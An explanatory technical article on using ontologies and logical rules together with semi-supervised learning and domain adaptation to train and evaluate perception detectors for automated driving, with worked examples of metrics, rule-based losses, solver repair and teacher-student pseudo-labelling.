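# Ontologies, semi-supervised learning and domain adaptation in safety-critical perception

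## What are the three methods, and why combine them in safety-critical perception?

Perception is the part of a self-driving car, automated train or mobile robot that turns camera images or laser scans into a description of the surroundings, including where pedestrians and vehicles are and whether a traffic light is red. It is safety-critical because the machine plans its path from that description and may drive into anyone who is missing from it. Most current perception systems are neural networks that learn from hand-labelled examples and work best in conditions similar to those examples. Labelling is slow and expensive, and although there are plenty of labelled examples for daylight and dry roads, there are few for night, fog, unfamiliar cities and new sensors.

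Three methods are commonly used when training data costs too much and never covers everything. Semi-supervised learning trains the network on both labelled and unlabelled images. Domain adaptation adjusts a network to conditions for which it has few or no labels. An ontology supplies written knowledge by formally describing the kinds of things in a domain, their properties and relations, and the axioms that hold among them. *AI as Key Technology for Pattern Recognition and Situational Awareness* (Andert, Niemeijer and colleagues, 2022), a talk from the German Aerospace Center, lists all three as remedies for these data problems.

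### What a detector reports, and how to score it

Much of the research concerns detectors. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026), a survey of detection across changing conditions, represents a detector's output for an image x as a set f(x) = {(bᵢ, cᵢ, sᵢ)}, where each detection has a box b, a class label c and a confidence score s. The raw set usually contains many boxes with low scores, so engineers choose an operating threshold, and the deployed system reports only the boxes that score at or above it.

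Testers then compare the reported boxes with boxes that people drew. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) count a pedestrian as a hit if the area shared by a reported box and the drawn box is more than half of the area they cover together. A pedestrian without such a reported box is a miss, and a reported box that matches no pedestrian is a false alarm. The miss rate is the share of pedestrians that are missed, recall is the share of pedestrians that are hits, and precision is the share of reported boxes that are hits.

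Research papers usually report a different number first, mean average precision (mAP). The simplest way to calculate average precision for one class is to rank all boxes by score, go down the list recording the precision each time a box matches another real object, and divide the sum of these values by the number of real objects. mAP is the mean of this result over all classes. It depends on the whole ranking rather than on a particular score threshold.

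An invented example shows how much the two measures can differ. A test set contains ten pedestrians, and the operating threshold is 0.5. Detector A gives four pedestrians scores above 0.5, five scores between 0.2 and 0.5, and all its false alarms scores below 0.2, so it ranks nine of the ten pedestrians above every false alarm. Detector B finds eight pedestrians, all with scores above 0.5, but gives its two highest scores to a litter bin and a shadow.

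| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Miss rate | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 4 | 6 | 0 | 60% | 0.90 |
| Detector B | 8 | 2 | 2 | 20% | 0.51 |

For A, the sum is nine times 1, divided by ten, which gives 0.9. For B, it is 1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5 and so on up to 8/10, again divided by ten, which gives about 0.51. A ranks its detections much better than B, but at this threshold it would be a much worse detector to use in a car. Lowering A's threshold to 0.2 would fix this, but finding the right value requires labelled images from the conditions in which the car will drive. Average precision depends only on the order of the scores, so darkness could halve every score without changing it, even as the detector missed more objects at the same threshold.

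Something similar happens with real detectors. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (Becker, Weiss and Hübner, 2026) tested one unchanged person detector on clean photographs and on copies degraded in 17 ways, including noise, blur and weather effects. The threshold that best balanced precision and recall was about 0.27 on clean images and about 0.05 on pixelated ones.

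### A detector trained on clear days

One example recurs throughout. Engineers have trained a camera detector on labelled images taken on clear days, and it must now work at night and in fog. They can record as many images as they like in these conditions, but they have no labels for them.

In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) set a detector's threshold on clear-day images from the driving dataset BDD100K, allowing it to miss 20% of objects. With the same threshold, it missed 28 to 36% at night. On a smaller set of bad-weather photographs, it missed about 25% in fog with a single threshold for all weathers. The detector had been trained on general photographs, not clear-day driving, so these results show only the effect of moving a threshold from one condition to another. They don't measure how much worse a detector trained only on clear days would do.

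They also tried setting a separate threshold for night. This brought the misses back within the 20% allowance but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for any car to act on. It also used labelled night images, which the engineers in the running example do not have. Better scores at night therefore have to come from changing the detector itself.

### Learning from images without labels

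Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a small labelled set and a large unlabelled set from the same conditions, such as a thousand labelled clear-day images and a hundred thousand unlabelled ones. It needs an assumption that connects the two sets. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022), a survey, gives the usual one, smoothness: if two examples lie close together in a region where data are dense, their correct outputs should also be close. In a common method, the model first predicts on a lightly altered copy of an unlabelled image. If its confidence is high enough, that prediction becomes a pseudo-label, and the model is trained to give the same answer on a heavily altered copy. Detection systems often use a teacher network to produce the pseudo-labels and a student network to learn from them. The known danger is confirmation bias, in which wrong pseudo-labels reinforce the errors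 that produced them. *Adapt, Label, Distill* (2026) attributes part of this problem to the teacher having learned mostly from the same few labels as the student. Discarding doubtful pseudo-labels is also risky, because the object is still in the image and the student may learn to treat it as background, even if it is a pedestrian.

Unsupervised domain adaptation combines labelled data from one set of conditions (the source domain), or a model trained on that data, with unlabelled data from another (the target domain). In the running example, clear days are the source, and night and fog are two targets. The domains can differ in more than light and weather. Deshmukh and colleagues distinguish five causes of difficulty: changed appearance, changed class frequencies (label shift), changed scene layout and background, learned features that no longer separate the classes, and flaws in the source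 labels that carry over into pseudo-labels. If fewer cyclists ride after dark, for example, a night-time detector faces label shift even with a perfect camera. Some adaptation methods make the network's internal features similar in both domains, and others train on pseudo-labels from the target.

Semi-supervised learning and domain adaptation overlap so much that one algorithm can serve both. *AdaMatch* (Berthelot, Roelofs and colleagues, 2021) treats the shift between labelled and unlabelled data as the main difference between them, and applies a single method with the same settings to both problems. It also tests the method on a third problem, semi-supervised domain adaptation, where a few target labels exist. On DomainNet, an image-classification benchmark, one labelled target example per class raised target-domain accuracy by 6.1%, and five raised it by 13.6%. These numbers may not transfer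 to detection, which is harder to adapt than classification, but they suggest that even a little reliable information about the target is useful.

A confident prediction is usually a reasonable pseudo-label when the labelled and unlabelled images come from the same conditions, but domain shift is still a problem because it makes the model least reliable on the images it has to label itself. AdaMatch also steers its pseudo-labels towards the source's class frequencies when the target's are unknown, and Berthelot and colleagues acknowledge that this can degrade the model if the frequencies differ much.

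### What an ontology contains

A very small road ontology might have the classes human, pedestrian, bicyclist, bicycle and vulnerable road user, and four axioms:

- Pedestrian ⊑ VulnerableRoadUser
- Bicyclist ⊑ VulnerableRoadUser
- Pedestrian ⊓ Bicyclist ⊑ ⊥
- Bicyclist ≡ Human ⊓ ∃rides.Bicycle

The first two build a hierarchy in which every pedestrian and every bicyclist is a vulnerable road user. The third uses ⊥, the empty class, to exclude anything from being both a pedestrian and a bicyclist. The last uses the relation "rides" to define a bicyclist as a human who rides a bicycle.

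Suppose a perception system outputs three facts about a scene: h is a human, b is a bicycle, and h rides b. A reasoner, a program that derives the logical consequences of axioms and facts, can infer that h is a bicyclist, and therefore a vulnerable road user and not a pedestrian. If the system has also labelled h as a pedestrian, the reasoner finds a contradiction.

The definition of a bicyclist comes from an ontology of urban traffic that Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues built to find dangerous situations in traffic recordings, described in *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022). It consists of 26 files in OWL2, a standard ontology language, and covers roads, roadside structures, moving objects, weather, time, geometry and physics. It follows the open-world assumption, under which a statement that can't be derived counts as unknown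 rather than false. In the paper's example, the perception system fails to detect a person in a carnival costume. The reasoner has no fact about this person, but it does not conclude that the road is empty.

Few experiments with neural networks use an ontology this rich. Most use either a class tree, which would keep only the two hierarchy axioms above, or a list of rules, each a logical statement that correct outputs must satisfy. The best-known rule list for driving comes from *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022), which has 243 rules over 41 labels for the objects in 22 driving videos. A typical rule is "A traffic light is not both red and green", and 214 of the 243 are exclusions of this kind. The rules reduce the possible label combinations from about two trillion to about five million. Each rule covers only the labels on a single box, so none can relate a person in one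 box to a bicycle in another, as the definition of a bicyclist does. A good or bad result with such a list is therefore weak evidence of what a full ontology would do.

Knowledge injection means using any of these kinds of written knowledge in a learned model's training, labels, architecture or outputs. For example, a rule can become a penalty during training, or a solver can repair outputs that break the rule.

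### Why combine them

Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues (2022) argue in *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* that no training set can cover every situation on the road. For example, nobody can collect real footage of the test car about to hit someone. People cope with rare situations using background knowledge, but a network has only the patterns in its training data.

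Background knowledge could help the clear-day detector in two ways. First, it may stay true when appearance changes. A cyclist at night may be visible only as a lamp and a moving outline but is still a human riding a bicycle, and a traffic light in fog still cannot be red and green together. Second, it may replace some of the missing labels. If the detector labels a light both red and green in an unlabelled night image, at least one of those labels is wrong, and no human has to look at the image to establish that. Engineers could discard or correct the prediction before it became a pseudo-label, which would combine all three methods in one training step. Rules also take little effort to write. Giunchiglia and colleagues call the effort of writing all 243 negligible compared with that of annotating the videos.

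There are reasons for caution. Andert and colleagues note that automatic adaptation helps when the shift between domains is small, and the shift from noon to a foggy night may not be small. Knowledge that holds everywhere also tends to be weak. Giunchiglia and colleagues left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because pedestrians sometimes cross elsewhere, and they kept only rules that every human label in the dataset satisfied. The remaining rules are mostly exclusions, and a detector can miss a pedestrian entirely without violating them.

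### Which properties safety depends on

Whether the combination works depends on what one measures. Deshmukh and colleagues reviewed several dozen adaptation methods and found that almost none explicitly addressed recall or calibration. Six properties matter for the detector in the running example.

- Miss rate on pedestrians and cyclists, at the operating threshold. Feifel and colleagues call avoiding misses the main objective of pedestrian detection for automated driving, and they add that misses are not equal. At 30 km/h they put the distance for an emergency stop at 22 metres, so a missed person within that range matters more than one in a distant crowd. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) keeps mAP as its main score but reports hits, misses and false alarms at a fixed threshold beside it, for the same reason.
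- Calibration, the agreement between confidence and correctness. Of all detections with a score of 0.8, about 80% should be right. Calibration can fail in a new domain even after a method has successfully aligned the features, and both the operating threshold and the choice of pseudo-labels depend on it.
- Worst-class performance. *ROD-Dataset* (2026), a benchmark for systems that warn pedestrians of obstacles, has 36.2% of its test objects in just two classes, person and car. A detector could score well overall and miss every fire hydrant. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) applies the same thinking within one class and calculates a separate miss rate for each subgroup of pedestrians.
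- Robustness, meaning how well performance holds up under disturbances that the adaptation did not prepare for. *AegisBench* (2026), a test of person detectors for search and rescue from the air, sets each detector's threshold once on clean images and keeps it through 28 conditions, because a real system must commit to a threshold before the mission.
- Rule compliance, the share of outputs that break no rule. Giunchiglia and colleagues tested six video detectors, and at every threshold they tried, more than 90% of the predictions broke at least one of the 243 rules. A higher mAP did not go with fewer breaches.
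- Performance retained in the source domain. A car that drives through a foggy night drives again the next morning. The formal goal that Deshmukh and colleagues set out for adaptation is to minimise error in the target domain, on condition that the detector's candidate boxes cover nearly as many real objects there as in the source. A detector that had become worse by day would find that condition easier to meet.

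## How does an ontology become part of a neural network?

A neural network outputs numbers and an ontology consists of logical axioms, so engineers need to translate between the two. They usually start by turning the axioms into statements about the network's output labels. They can then penalize the network during training when an output violates a statement (a soft constraint), or enforce the statements on every output (a hard constraint).

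### From axioms to clauses

Each class in the ontology gets its own output label, so every box carries a score for pedestrian, another for bicyclist, and so on. Each axiom then becomes one or more clauses. A clause is a list of labels, some with "not" (¬) in front of them, joined by "or" (∨). It is true when at least one item on the list is true. The four axioms of the small road ontology become:

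| Axiom | Clause | Meaning for one box |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian ⊑ VulnerableRoadUser | ¬Pedestrian ∨ VulnerableRoadUser | A pedestrian also has the label "vulnerable road user" |
| Bicyclist ⊑ VulnerableRoadUser | ¬Bicyclist ∨ VulnerableRoadUser | So does a bicyclist |
| Pedestrian ⊓ Bicyclist ⊑ ⊥ | ¬Pedestrian ∨ ¬Bicyclist | No box has both labels |
| Bicyclist ≡ Human ⊓ ∃rides.Bicycle | ¬Bicyclist ∨ Human | A bicyclist is a human; the riding is lost |

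The definition of a bicyclist can be only partly translated, because it connects a person to a bicycle, which has its own box. An engineer could add the label "rides a bicycle" to the person's box, but the network would then have to predict that label from the image, and no axiom would connect the prediction to the bicycle it had detected. *A fuzzy loss for ontology classification* (2024) avoids this problem by using only subclass and disjointness axioms (the types in the first three rows), which are common in ontologies of every field.

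The open-world assumption also disappears. A reasoner treats a missing fact as unknown, but Giunchiglia and colleagues define a prediction so that every label on every box is true if its score exceeds the threshold and false otherwise. One of the rules in ROAD-R, their driving dataset, requires everything except a traffic light to have a location, such as a lane or a pavement. A pedestrian with no location label breaks this rule in ROAD-R, whereas a reasoner given the same rule as an OWL axiom would infer that the pedestrian has a location that hasn't been recorded.

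Clauses also describe a dataset's labels, which can differ from the things they name. The ROAD-R list includes "A cyclist cannot brake", which makes sense only because the dataset's label for braking refers to brake lights. It also includes "A red traffic light cannot be amber", which fits the labels because the annotators gave each light at most one colour. However, the videos come from Oxford, and British traffic lights show red and amber together just before they turn green. Anyone who reuses the list with other labels therefore has to check every rule again.

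Engineers can keep relations between objects by training with rules about several objects at once, as *T-Norms Driven Loss Functions for Machine Learning* (Marra, Giannini and colleagues, 2019) describes. One network could score each box for "human" and "bicycle", another could score each pair of boxes for "rides", and the training program would evaluate a rule that uses these scores for every combination of boxes. "For all" becomes the lowest score over the combinations, and "there exists" becomes the highest. An image with 100 boxes has 9,900 ordered pairs, so the amount of computation rises quickly with the number of boxes.

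Another option is to reason about the scene after detection. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes Knowledge-based Entity Prediction, which converts a detected scene into a graph that follows a driving-scene ontology and uses the graph to predict which objects the detector has missed. On real driving data, its first prediction was right 87% of the time. Clauses about the labels on a box can't identify missed objects, because those objects have no box.

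The other major loss is time, because a clause covers only the labels on one box in one frame. A detector that labels the same person a pedestrian in one frame and a cyclist in the next therefore breaks none of ROAD-R's 243 rules. Manas and colleagues describe temporal logics, which add operators such as "eventually" and can express, for example, the rule that a car facing a red light must eventually stop before the junction.

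### Soft constraints

A score of 0.7 for "moving" is neither true nor false, so a soft constraint needs versions of "not", "and" and "or" that work on numbers between 0 and 1. "Not a" becomes 1 − a. For "and" and "or", researchers commonly choose among three pairs of formulas, called the Gödel, Łukasiewicz and product relaxations.

*Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2024) gives a small example with two rules: anything that moves is a car (¬Moving ∨ Car), and nothing is both moving and stopped (¬Moving ∨ ¬Stopped). For one box, the network outputs 0.1 for Car, 0.7 for Moving and 0.3 for Stopped.

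| Relaxation | a and b | a or b | ¬Moving ∨ Car | ¬Moving ∨ ¬Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(1, a + b) | 0.4 | 1 |
| Product | ab | a + b − ab | 0.37 | 0.79 |

"Not Moving" scores 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. For the first rule, the Gödel score is the larger of 0.3 and 0.1, which is 0.3. The Łukasiewicz score is their sum, 0.4, and the product score is 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.03 = 0.37. For the second rule, the Łukasiewicz sum reaches 1, so this relaxation counts the rule as fully satisfied even though the network still gives both labels nonzero scores.

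During training, each rule's shortfall from 1 becomes a penalty. Giunchiglia and colleagues add this term to the usual detection loss:

L = α Σᵢ (1 − t(rᵢ))

Here t(rᵢ) is the score of rule i, and α sets the weight of the rules. With α = 1, the penalty for the example box is 1.0 under the Gödel relaxation, 0.6 under Łukasiewicz and 0.84 under the product relaxation.

Training then adjusts the scores to reduce the penalty, and the formula determines which scores change. For the first rule, the Gödel formula uses only the larger of the two parts, "not Moving", so training lowers Moving and leaves Car unchanged. With the Łukasiewicz formula, training lowers Moving and raises Car equally. Under the product relaxation, a small cut in Moving improves the rule's score by 0.9 times the size of the cut, while an equal rise in Car improves it by only 0.7 times.

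Either change satisfies the rule. Lowering Moving to 0.1 gives a product score of 0.91, and raising Car to 0.9 gives 0.93. If the box contains a moving car that the network failed to recognise in fog, only the second change is correct. The ordinary loss favours the correct change when the image is labelled. Without a label, training may satisfy the rule through the wrong change. This is called a reasoning shortcut, a problem that *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) introduces.

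Unlike this example, 214 of ROAD-R's 243 rules are exclusions, such as "not red or not green", and lowering a score is the only way to reduce their penalty. A box with no labels satisfies every rule except two, which require each box to have an agent (the dataset's word for a road user or traffic light) and, unless it is a traffic light, a location. Because a safe detector has to avoid misses, engineers who train with rules like these should check whether the rules have lowered the scores of real pedestrians.

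### The semantic loss

These penalties also depend on how someone writes a rule. "Not Moving, or Car" is logically the same as "not Moving, or both Moving and Car", but the longer version has a Łukasiewicz score of 0.3 instead of 0.4, and its product score changes too. Two engineers could therefore encode the same ontology and train different detectors.

The semantic loss avoids this by working with combinations of labels instead of the text of the rules. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, give it as:

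L = −log Σ_{y ⊨ K} Πᵢ p(yᵢ | x)

K stands for all the rules together, and the sum runs over every combination of labels y that satisfies them. The product is the probability that the network gives to one combination, treating its labels as independent. The loss is therefore the negative logarithm of the probability that the network's labels obey every rule. In the example, three labels make eight combinations, of which five obey both rules:

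| Permitted combination | Probability from the network | Share of the permitted total |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 0.189 | 54% |
| Stopped | 0.081 | 23% |
| Car, Moving | 0.049 | 14% |
| Car | 0.021 | 6% |
| Car, Stopped | 0.009 | 3% |
| Total | 0.349 | 100% |

The loss is −log 0.349, or about 1.05. Rewriting a rule doesn't change which combinations satisfy it, so the loss stays the same.

However, it does not solve the problem of direction. Nothing is moving in four of the five permitted combinations, and a small decrease in Moving raises the total almost twice as much as an equal increase in Car.

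The other difficulty is the size of the sum, which for ROAD-R covers millions of permitted combinations. Bortolotti and colleagues compile the rules into a circuit of additions and multiplications that computes the sum without listing every combination. This works for many rule sets but not all, because the general problem is computationally hard.

### Hard constraints: layers and solvers

Dickens, Pryor and colleagues (2024), in *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems*, point out that a penalty gives no guarantees after training, because the network does no logical reasoning when it makes a prediction. A hard constraint adds that reasoning, either inside the network or in a step after it.

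The semantic probabilistic layer, which Bortolotti and colleagues use, sits on top of the network. It sets the probability of every forbidden combination to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1:

p(y | x; K) = q(y | x) · c(y) / Z

Here q is the network's own probability, c(y) is 1 for a permitted combination and 0 for a forbidden one, and Z is the total probability of the permitted ones. Z is 0.349 in the example, and the last column of the table shows the layer's output.

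Before the layer is applied, the most probable combination is the label Moving alone, with a probability of 0.441, which breaks the first rule. Afterwards, the most probable combination is no label at all, which satisfies both rules but no longer indicates that something is moving. ROAD-R's requirement that every box has an agent would rule out this result, and a network trained together with the layer can learn scores that avoid it. Even so, an output can satisfy every rule and be further from the truth than it was before the layer.

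Other layers accept only certain kinds of rules. Giunchiglia and colleagues note that one of them, the coherent-by-construction network, needs at least one label without "not" in each rule, so it can enforce a class tree but none of the 214 exclusions. Another, MultiplexNet, rewrites the rules as a list of alternatives and gives the network a separate output for each alternative. It can also handle rules with simple arithmetic.

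Dickens and colleagues explain that answering queries exactly in many logics is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a set of clauses, and that under standard assumptions no network of reasonable size can do this for every rule set. Designers therefore restrict the logic or accept approximate answers.

A solver can repair the labels without access to the network, so a company can apply it to a detector bought from someone else. Giunchiglia and colleagues treat the repair as a weighted partial MaxSAT problem. The solver receives the rules, which it must satisfy, and the network's labels, each of which it may change for a stated penalty. It then finds the set of changes that satisfies every rule with the lowest total penalty. The problem is hard in theory, but with 41 labels the solver took only about a millisecond.

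The correction depends on the penalty for changing each label. With a threshold of 0.5, the box in the example has only the label Moving. Removing Moving or adding Car would each correct the box's labels with one change, so minimising the number of changes doesn't favour either one. Giunchiglia and colleagues also tried setting the penalty to the label's average precision multiplied by the network's confidence in its current answer. That confidence is 0.7 for "Moving" and 0.9 for "not Car", so if the two labels have the same average precision, removing Moving has the lower penalty.

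When repair changes a label, it sets the label's score 0.001 beyond the threshold. That score is a poor indication of how likely the label is to be correct, so repair can harm calibration. Repair can also cause serious errors that barely change mAP. If the solver wrongly lowers a label's score from 0.7 to 0.499, the label stays in the ranking and can still contribute to average precision, but the car's planning software never receives it.

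### Results on ROAD-R

Each video in ROAD-R is about eight minutes long, and the 41 labels cover 10 kinds of agent, 19 actions (including the three colours of a traffic light) and 12 locations. Giunchiglia and colleagues trained six versions of one video detector, which differed in how they combined information from successive frames, and tested how the 243 rules affected each one.

Without help from the rules, the detectors broke at least one rule in more than 90% of predictions at a threshold of 0.1, and in 99% at 0.9. A box on which no label reaches the threshold breaks exactly two rules, and the average prediction broke about two, so many of the violations are probably boxes with too few labels rather than contradictory ones. That would also explain why the share rises with the threshold. But all six detectors also made real contradictions, labelling at least one traffic light both red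 and green.

The table below gives mAP calculated frame by frame, counting a predicted box as correct at an overlap of 0.5. The penalty is the Łukasiewicz version, and the weighted repair uses average precision multiplied by confidence.

| Detector | No rules | Penalty | Repair, fewest changes | Repair, weighted | Penalty and weighted repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2D | 27.57 | 27.57 | 27.41 | 27.69 | 27.86 |
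| I3D | 30.12 | 31.03 | 29.86 | 30.15 | 31.21 |
| RCGRU | 30.78 | 31.78 | 30.56 | 30.78 | 31.81 |
| RCLSTM | 30.49 | 31.63 | 30.09 | 30.51 | 31.65 |
| RCN | 29.64 | 31.02 | 29.39 | 29.82 | 31.02 |
| SlowFast | 28.79 | 28.47 | 28.51 | 28.86 | 28.56 |

Soft constraints raised accuracy in 22 of 36 comparisons with the original detectors, lowered it in 13 and left it unchanged in one. The comparisons covered six detectors, three relaxations and two overlap thresholds (0.5 and 0.75). Each result is the best of three values of α, so these counts somewhat overstate the method's benefit. The largest gains were about 1.4 points, and no relaxation was best in every case.

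The penalties did not significantly reduce the number of predictions that broke a rule. A penalty can improve many scores without moving them across the threshold. For example, a box that scores 0.9 for red and 0.8 for green still breaks the rule if training lowers the green score to 0.6.

Repair is designed to remove every violation, and it did. When the solver made the fewest possible changes, accuracy at an overlap of 0.5 fell by 0.16 to 0.40 points for all six detectors, and accuracy at 0.75 also fell slightly. The weighted repair never lowered accuracy, but raised it by at most 0.18 points at 0.5. Making the fewest changes evidently works less well because it ignores how reliable each label is.

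The most accurate detector overall, RCGRU, used both methods. The soft-constraint penalty alone raised its accuracy from 30.78 to 31.78. The solver's repair provided the guarantee but added only another 0.03.

### Later results with the same rules

Stoian and colleagues reduced the memory needed to compute the penalty and tested it with fewer labels. The obvious method builds a table of every candidate box against every rule and every label, which they estimate takes about 100 GiB for a typical video detector. Most rules mention only two labels, so most of the table is empty. Their version skips the empty entries and runs on a GPU with less than 25 GiB of memory.

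They then trained one detector with different shares of the labelled data. The Gödel penalty raised mAP from 24.49 to 26.34 with 10% of the labels, and from 26.81 to 30.76 with 20%. The second result is close to the 31.56 that the detector reached without rules on 50%. With all the labels, the Gödel penalty lowered mAP by 1.23 points and the Łukasiewicz penalty raised it by 1.03. The product penalty made almost no difference at any share. These numbers come from the best training round on validation data, so a difference of about a point could be chance. The gain at 20% is less likely to be chance, and it supports the idea that rules can replace some missing labels. However, all the labels in this test came from the same set of videos as the test images. The running example is harder because it has enough clear-day labels but none for night or fog.

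*MOD-CL* (2024) combines a penalty with MaxSAT repair in a detector based on the fast, widely used YOLOv8. Adding the penalty improved every metric in its tests, which suggests that repair works better after training with the rules. *ROAD-Waymo* (2024) applies Gödel and Łukasiewicz penalties to a later dataset with footage from American cities. It also reports better performance, but training took about 2.75 times as long.

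Manas and colleagues use written knowledge to refine conformal prediction, which expresses uncertainty by replacing a single label with a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Knowledge-Refined Prediction Sets use a graph of which agents, actions and locations go together to remove implausible labels from these sets. On ROAD and ROAD-Waymo, the sets became up to 80% smaller and up to 30% more consistent in meaning, and they still contained the right label at the chosen rate. This guarantee normally holds only when the new images resemble those used to set up the method, so it would need checking on images taken at night and in fog.

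### Rules that models extract

Writing rules by hand requires someone who knows both driving and logic, and several groups have tried to automate the work.

Bortolotti and colleagues give a language model a list of the labels and a description of the rules in ordinary English, and ask it to write the rules formally. If the result contains a syntax error, the model receives the error message and tries again. Rules with correct syntax can still have the wrong meaning, so the researchers also count how many label combinations the model's rules and the experts' rules both permit.

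Of the open-weight models tested on 18 tasks, including ROAD-R, gpt-oss-120b was the strongest. With its best settings, it wrote usable rules for all 18 tasks, and for 16 of them the rules were logically identical to the experts'. One smaller model failed to produce usable rules for six tasks, and another failed for seven.

ROAD-R was the hardest case. Neither of the smaller models produced working rules, and gpt-oss-120b's rules forbade some valid combinations and permitted some invalid ones. A predictor with a semantic probabilistic layer scored an F1 (a balance of precision and recall) of 0.31 with the experts' rules and 0.22 with gpt-oss-120b's. Wrong rules may not fully explain this drop, because F1 also fell by 0.09 on another task where the two sets of rules were logically identical. A drop of this size can therefore come from training alone.

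Whether a rule is too strict or too loose matters more than how far off it is. Suppose a model writes "a pedestrian is on a pavement or a crossing". As a hard constraint, this rule would prevent the detector from ever reporting a pedestrian in the car's own lane, however clear the image, whereas a soft constraint would only bias training. Rules that were too loose did little harm in the experiments. On one task they permitted 75% more combinations than they should have, and F1 fell by 0.03 at most. Bortolotti and colleagues suggest that the network learns from its labels to avoid the extra combinations. They limit this explanation to test data that resemble the training data, so loose rules may do more harm in a detector trained without labelled night images.

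Other systems learn rules from images. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) uses a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to identify the objects, properties and actions in example images. A search program then looks for a rule that fits the examples. The resulting rules were more reliable than those the vision-language model wrote when asked directly, but they can still be too loose. Given 20 examples of one concept, the search found only the rule that someone is holding something, which fitted 96% of them. With 100 examples, it found a more precise rule about holding, walking and a surfboard.

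To prevent errors, *Concept-RuleNet* (2025) builds its rules from concepts that a vision-language model has identified in the training images, which makes invented concepts less likely. It also checks that each concept in a rule is present in a new image before using the rule. It uses the vision-language model to identify only simple visual features, because such models recognise attributes better than relations.

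Relations are what clauses about single boxes leave out, and Lin, Huang and Gong (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Spatial Reasoning in Segmentation*, try to recover them for segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. Their system, RelateSeg, asks a vision-language model about each pair of categories in an image, for example whether the cat is to the left or the right of the person. It then turns the answer into a clause about single pixels by inventing a category called "right of person":

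Cat(x) → RightOfPerson(x)

The new category covers everything to the right of the person's average horizontal position. A product-style penalty then lowers the score for "cat" at every pixel to the left of that position. On images with at least one such spatial relation, overlap with the correct regions rose from 53.7 to 54.8 on one dataset and from 30.3 to 30.7 on another.

RelateSeg checks the extracted relations twice. It gives each one back to the vision-language model as a yes-or-no question and drops those that don't get a "yes". It also looks for contradictions, such as a cat both left and right of the person, and has the model choose between them. Together, the two checks changed the overlap score by 0.1 points or less. The same model extracts the relations and checks them, so a consistent mistake would pass both checks.

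Translating the vision-language model's answer into clauses introduces some errors, even when the answer is reasonable. For example, if one person stands at each edge of the image, their average position is in the middle, so a cat just to the right of the left-hand person is wrongly treated as being to the left. Lin and colleagues found such errors in images that contain several objects of the same category, as most street scenes do. The method is also too slow for a car to use on the road, because it takes about 36 seconds per image, including about 14 to extract the relations, but engineers could run it on recorded images.

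## How do rules help a detector learn from unlabelled images?

Rules can expose a detector's errors even in unlabelled images, because they show when its predicted labels contradict each other, such as "red" and "green" on the same traffic light. Engineers can penalise the contradictory scores during training, or they can repair the labels and train on the corrected ones. They make these repairs within teacher-student training, where a student model learns from a teacher model's pseudo-labels.

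In the experiments below, the labelled and unlabelled images come from the same dataset, so the networks do not yet have to handle a change from clear days to night or fog. Many are on segmentation rather than detection.

### Training with a teacher and a student

*UniMatch V2* (2024) describes the standard recipe for segmentation, which is called FixMatch. Every training step uses some labelled images, from which the network learns in the ordinary way, and some unlabelled ones. For each unlabelled image, the training program takes four steps:

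1. It makes a weakly altered copy by resizing, cropping or flipping the image.
2. The teacher predicts a class for every pixel of this copy, and the most probable class becomes the pixel's pseudo-label.
3. If the teacher's confidence in a pixel is below a threshold τ, often 0.95, the program leaves that pixel out.
4. It makes a strongly altered copy, for example by changing the colours, blurring the image or pasting in a rectangle from another image (CutMix), and trains the student to predict the pseudo-labels on this copy.

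The loss is:

L = L_labelled + λ · (1/N) Σᵢ 1[cᵢ ≥ τ] · (−log p(ŷᵢ | sᵢ))

Here N is the number of pixels, ŷᵢ is the pseudo-label of pixel i, and cᵢ is the teacher's confidence in that label. The term p(ŷᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability the student assigns to the same class on the strongly altered copy. The bracket equals 1 if the confidence reaches τ and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the weight of the unlabelled images.

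Suppose the teacher is 97% confident that a pixel shows a cyclist, but the student, which sees a blurred, recoloured copy of the image, gives "cyclist" a probability of only 40%. The pixel adds −log 0.4, or about 0.92, to the sum, and training raises the student's score for "cyclist". If the teacher were only 80% confident, the pixel would add nothing. The teacher gets the easier copy because its predictions are better there, and the student gets the harder one because it would learn very little from an image on which it already agrees with the teacher.

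In the original method, the teacher and the student are the same network. Later versions often use a separate teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's. In *UniMatch V2*, after about 250 steps, each update sets the teacher's weights to 99.6% of their old values plus 0.4% of the student's, so a single bad batch barely changes the pseudo-labels.

*Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (2025) gives the equivalent loss for detectors. The teacher's boxes become pseudo-labels if their scores reach a threshold, and the student learns the position and class of each box. Discarding a box around a real object can teach the student to treat that object as background. This doesn't happen in segmentation, where discarded pixels drop out of the loss.

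### How confirmation bias arises

If the teacher mistakes a cyclist for a motorbike with 96% confidence, the error passes the filter, and the student learns to predict "motorbike" even when the image is blurred or recoloured. The teacher's weights then move towards the student's, so next time its confidence in the wrong label may be 98%. The unlabelled part of the loss can't correct the error, because it compares the student only with the teacher. The correction has to come from labelled images of other cyclists, which may be scarce.

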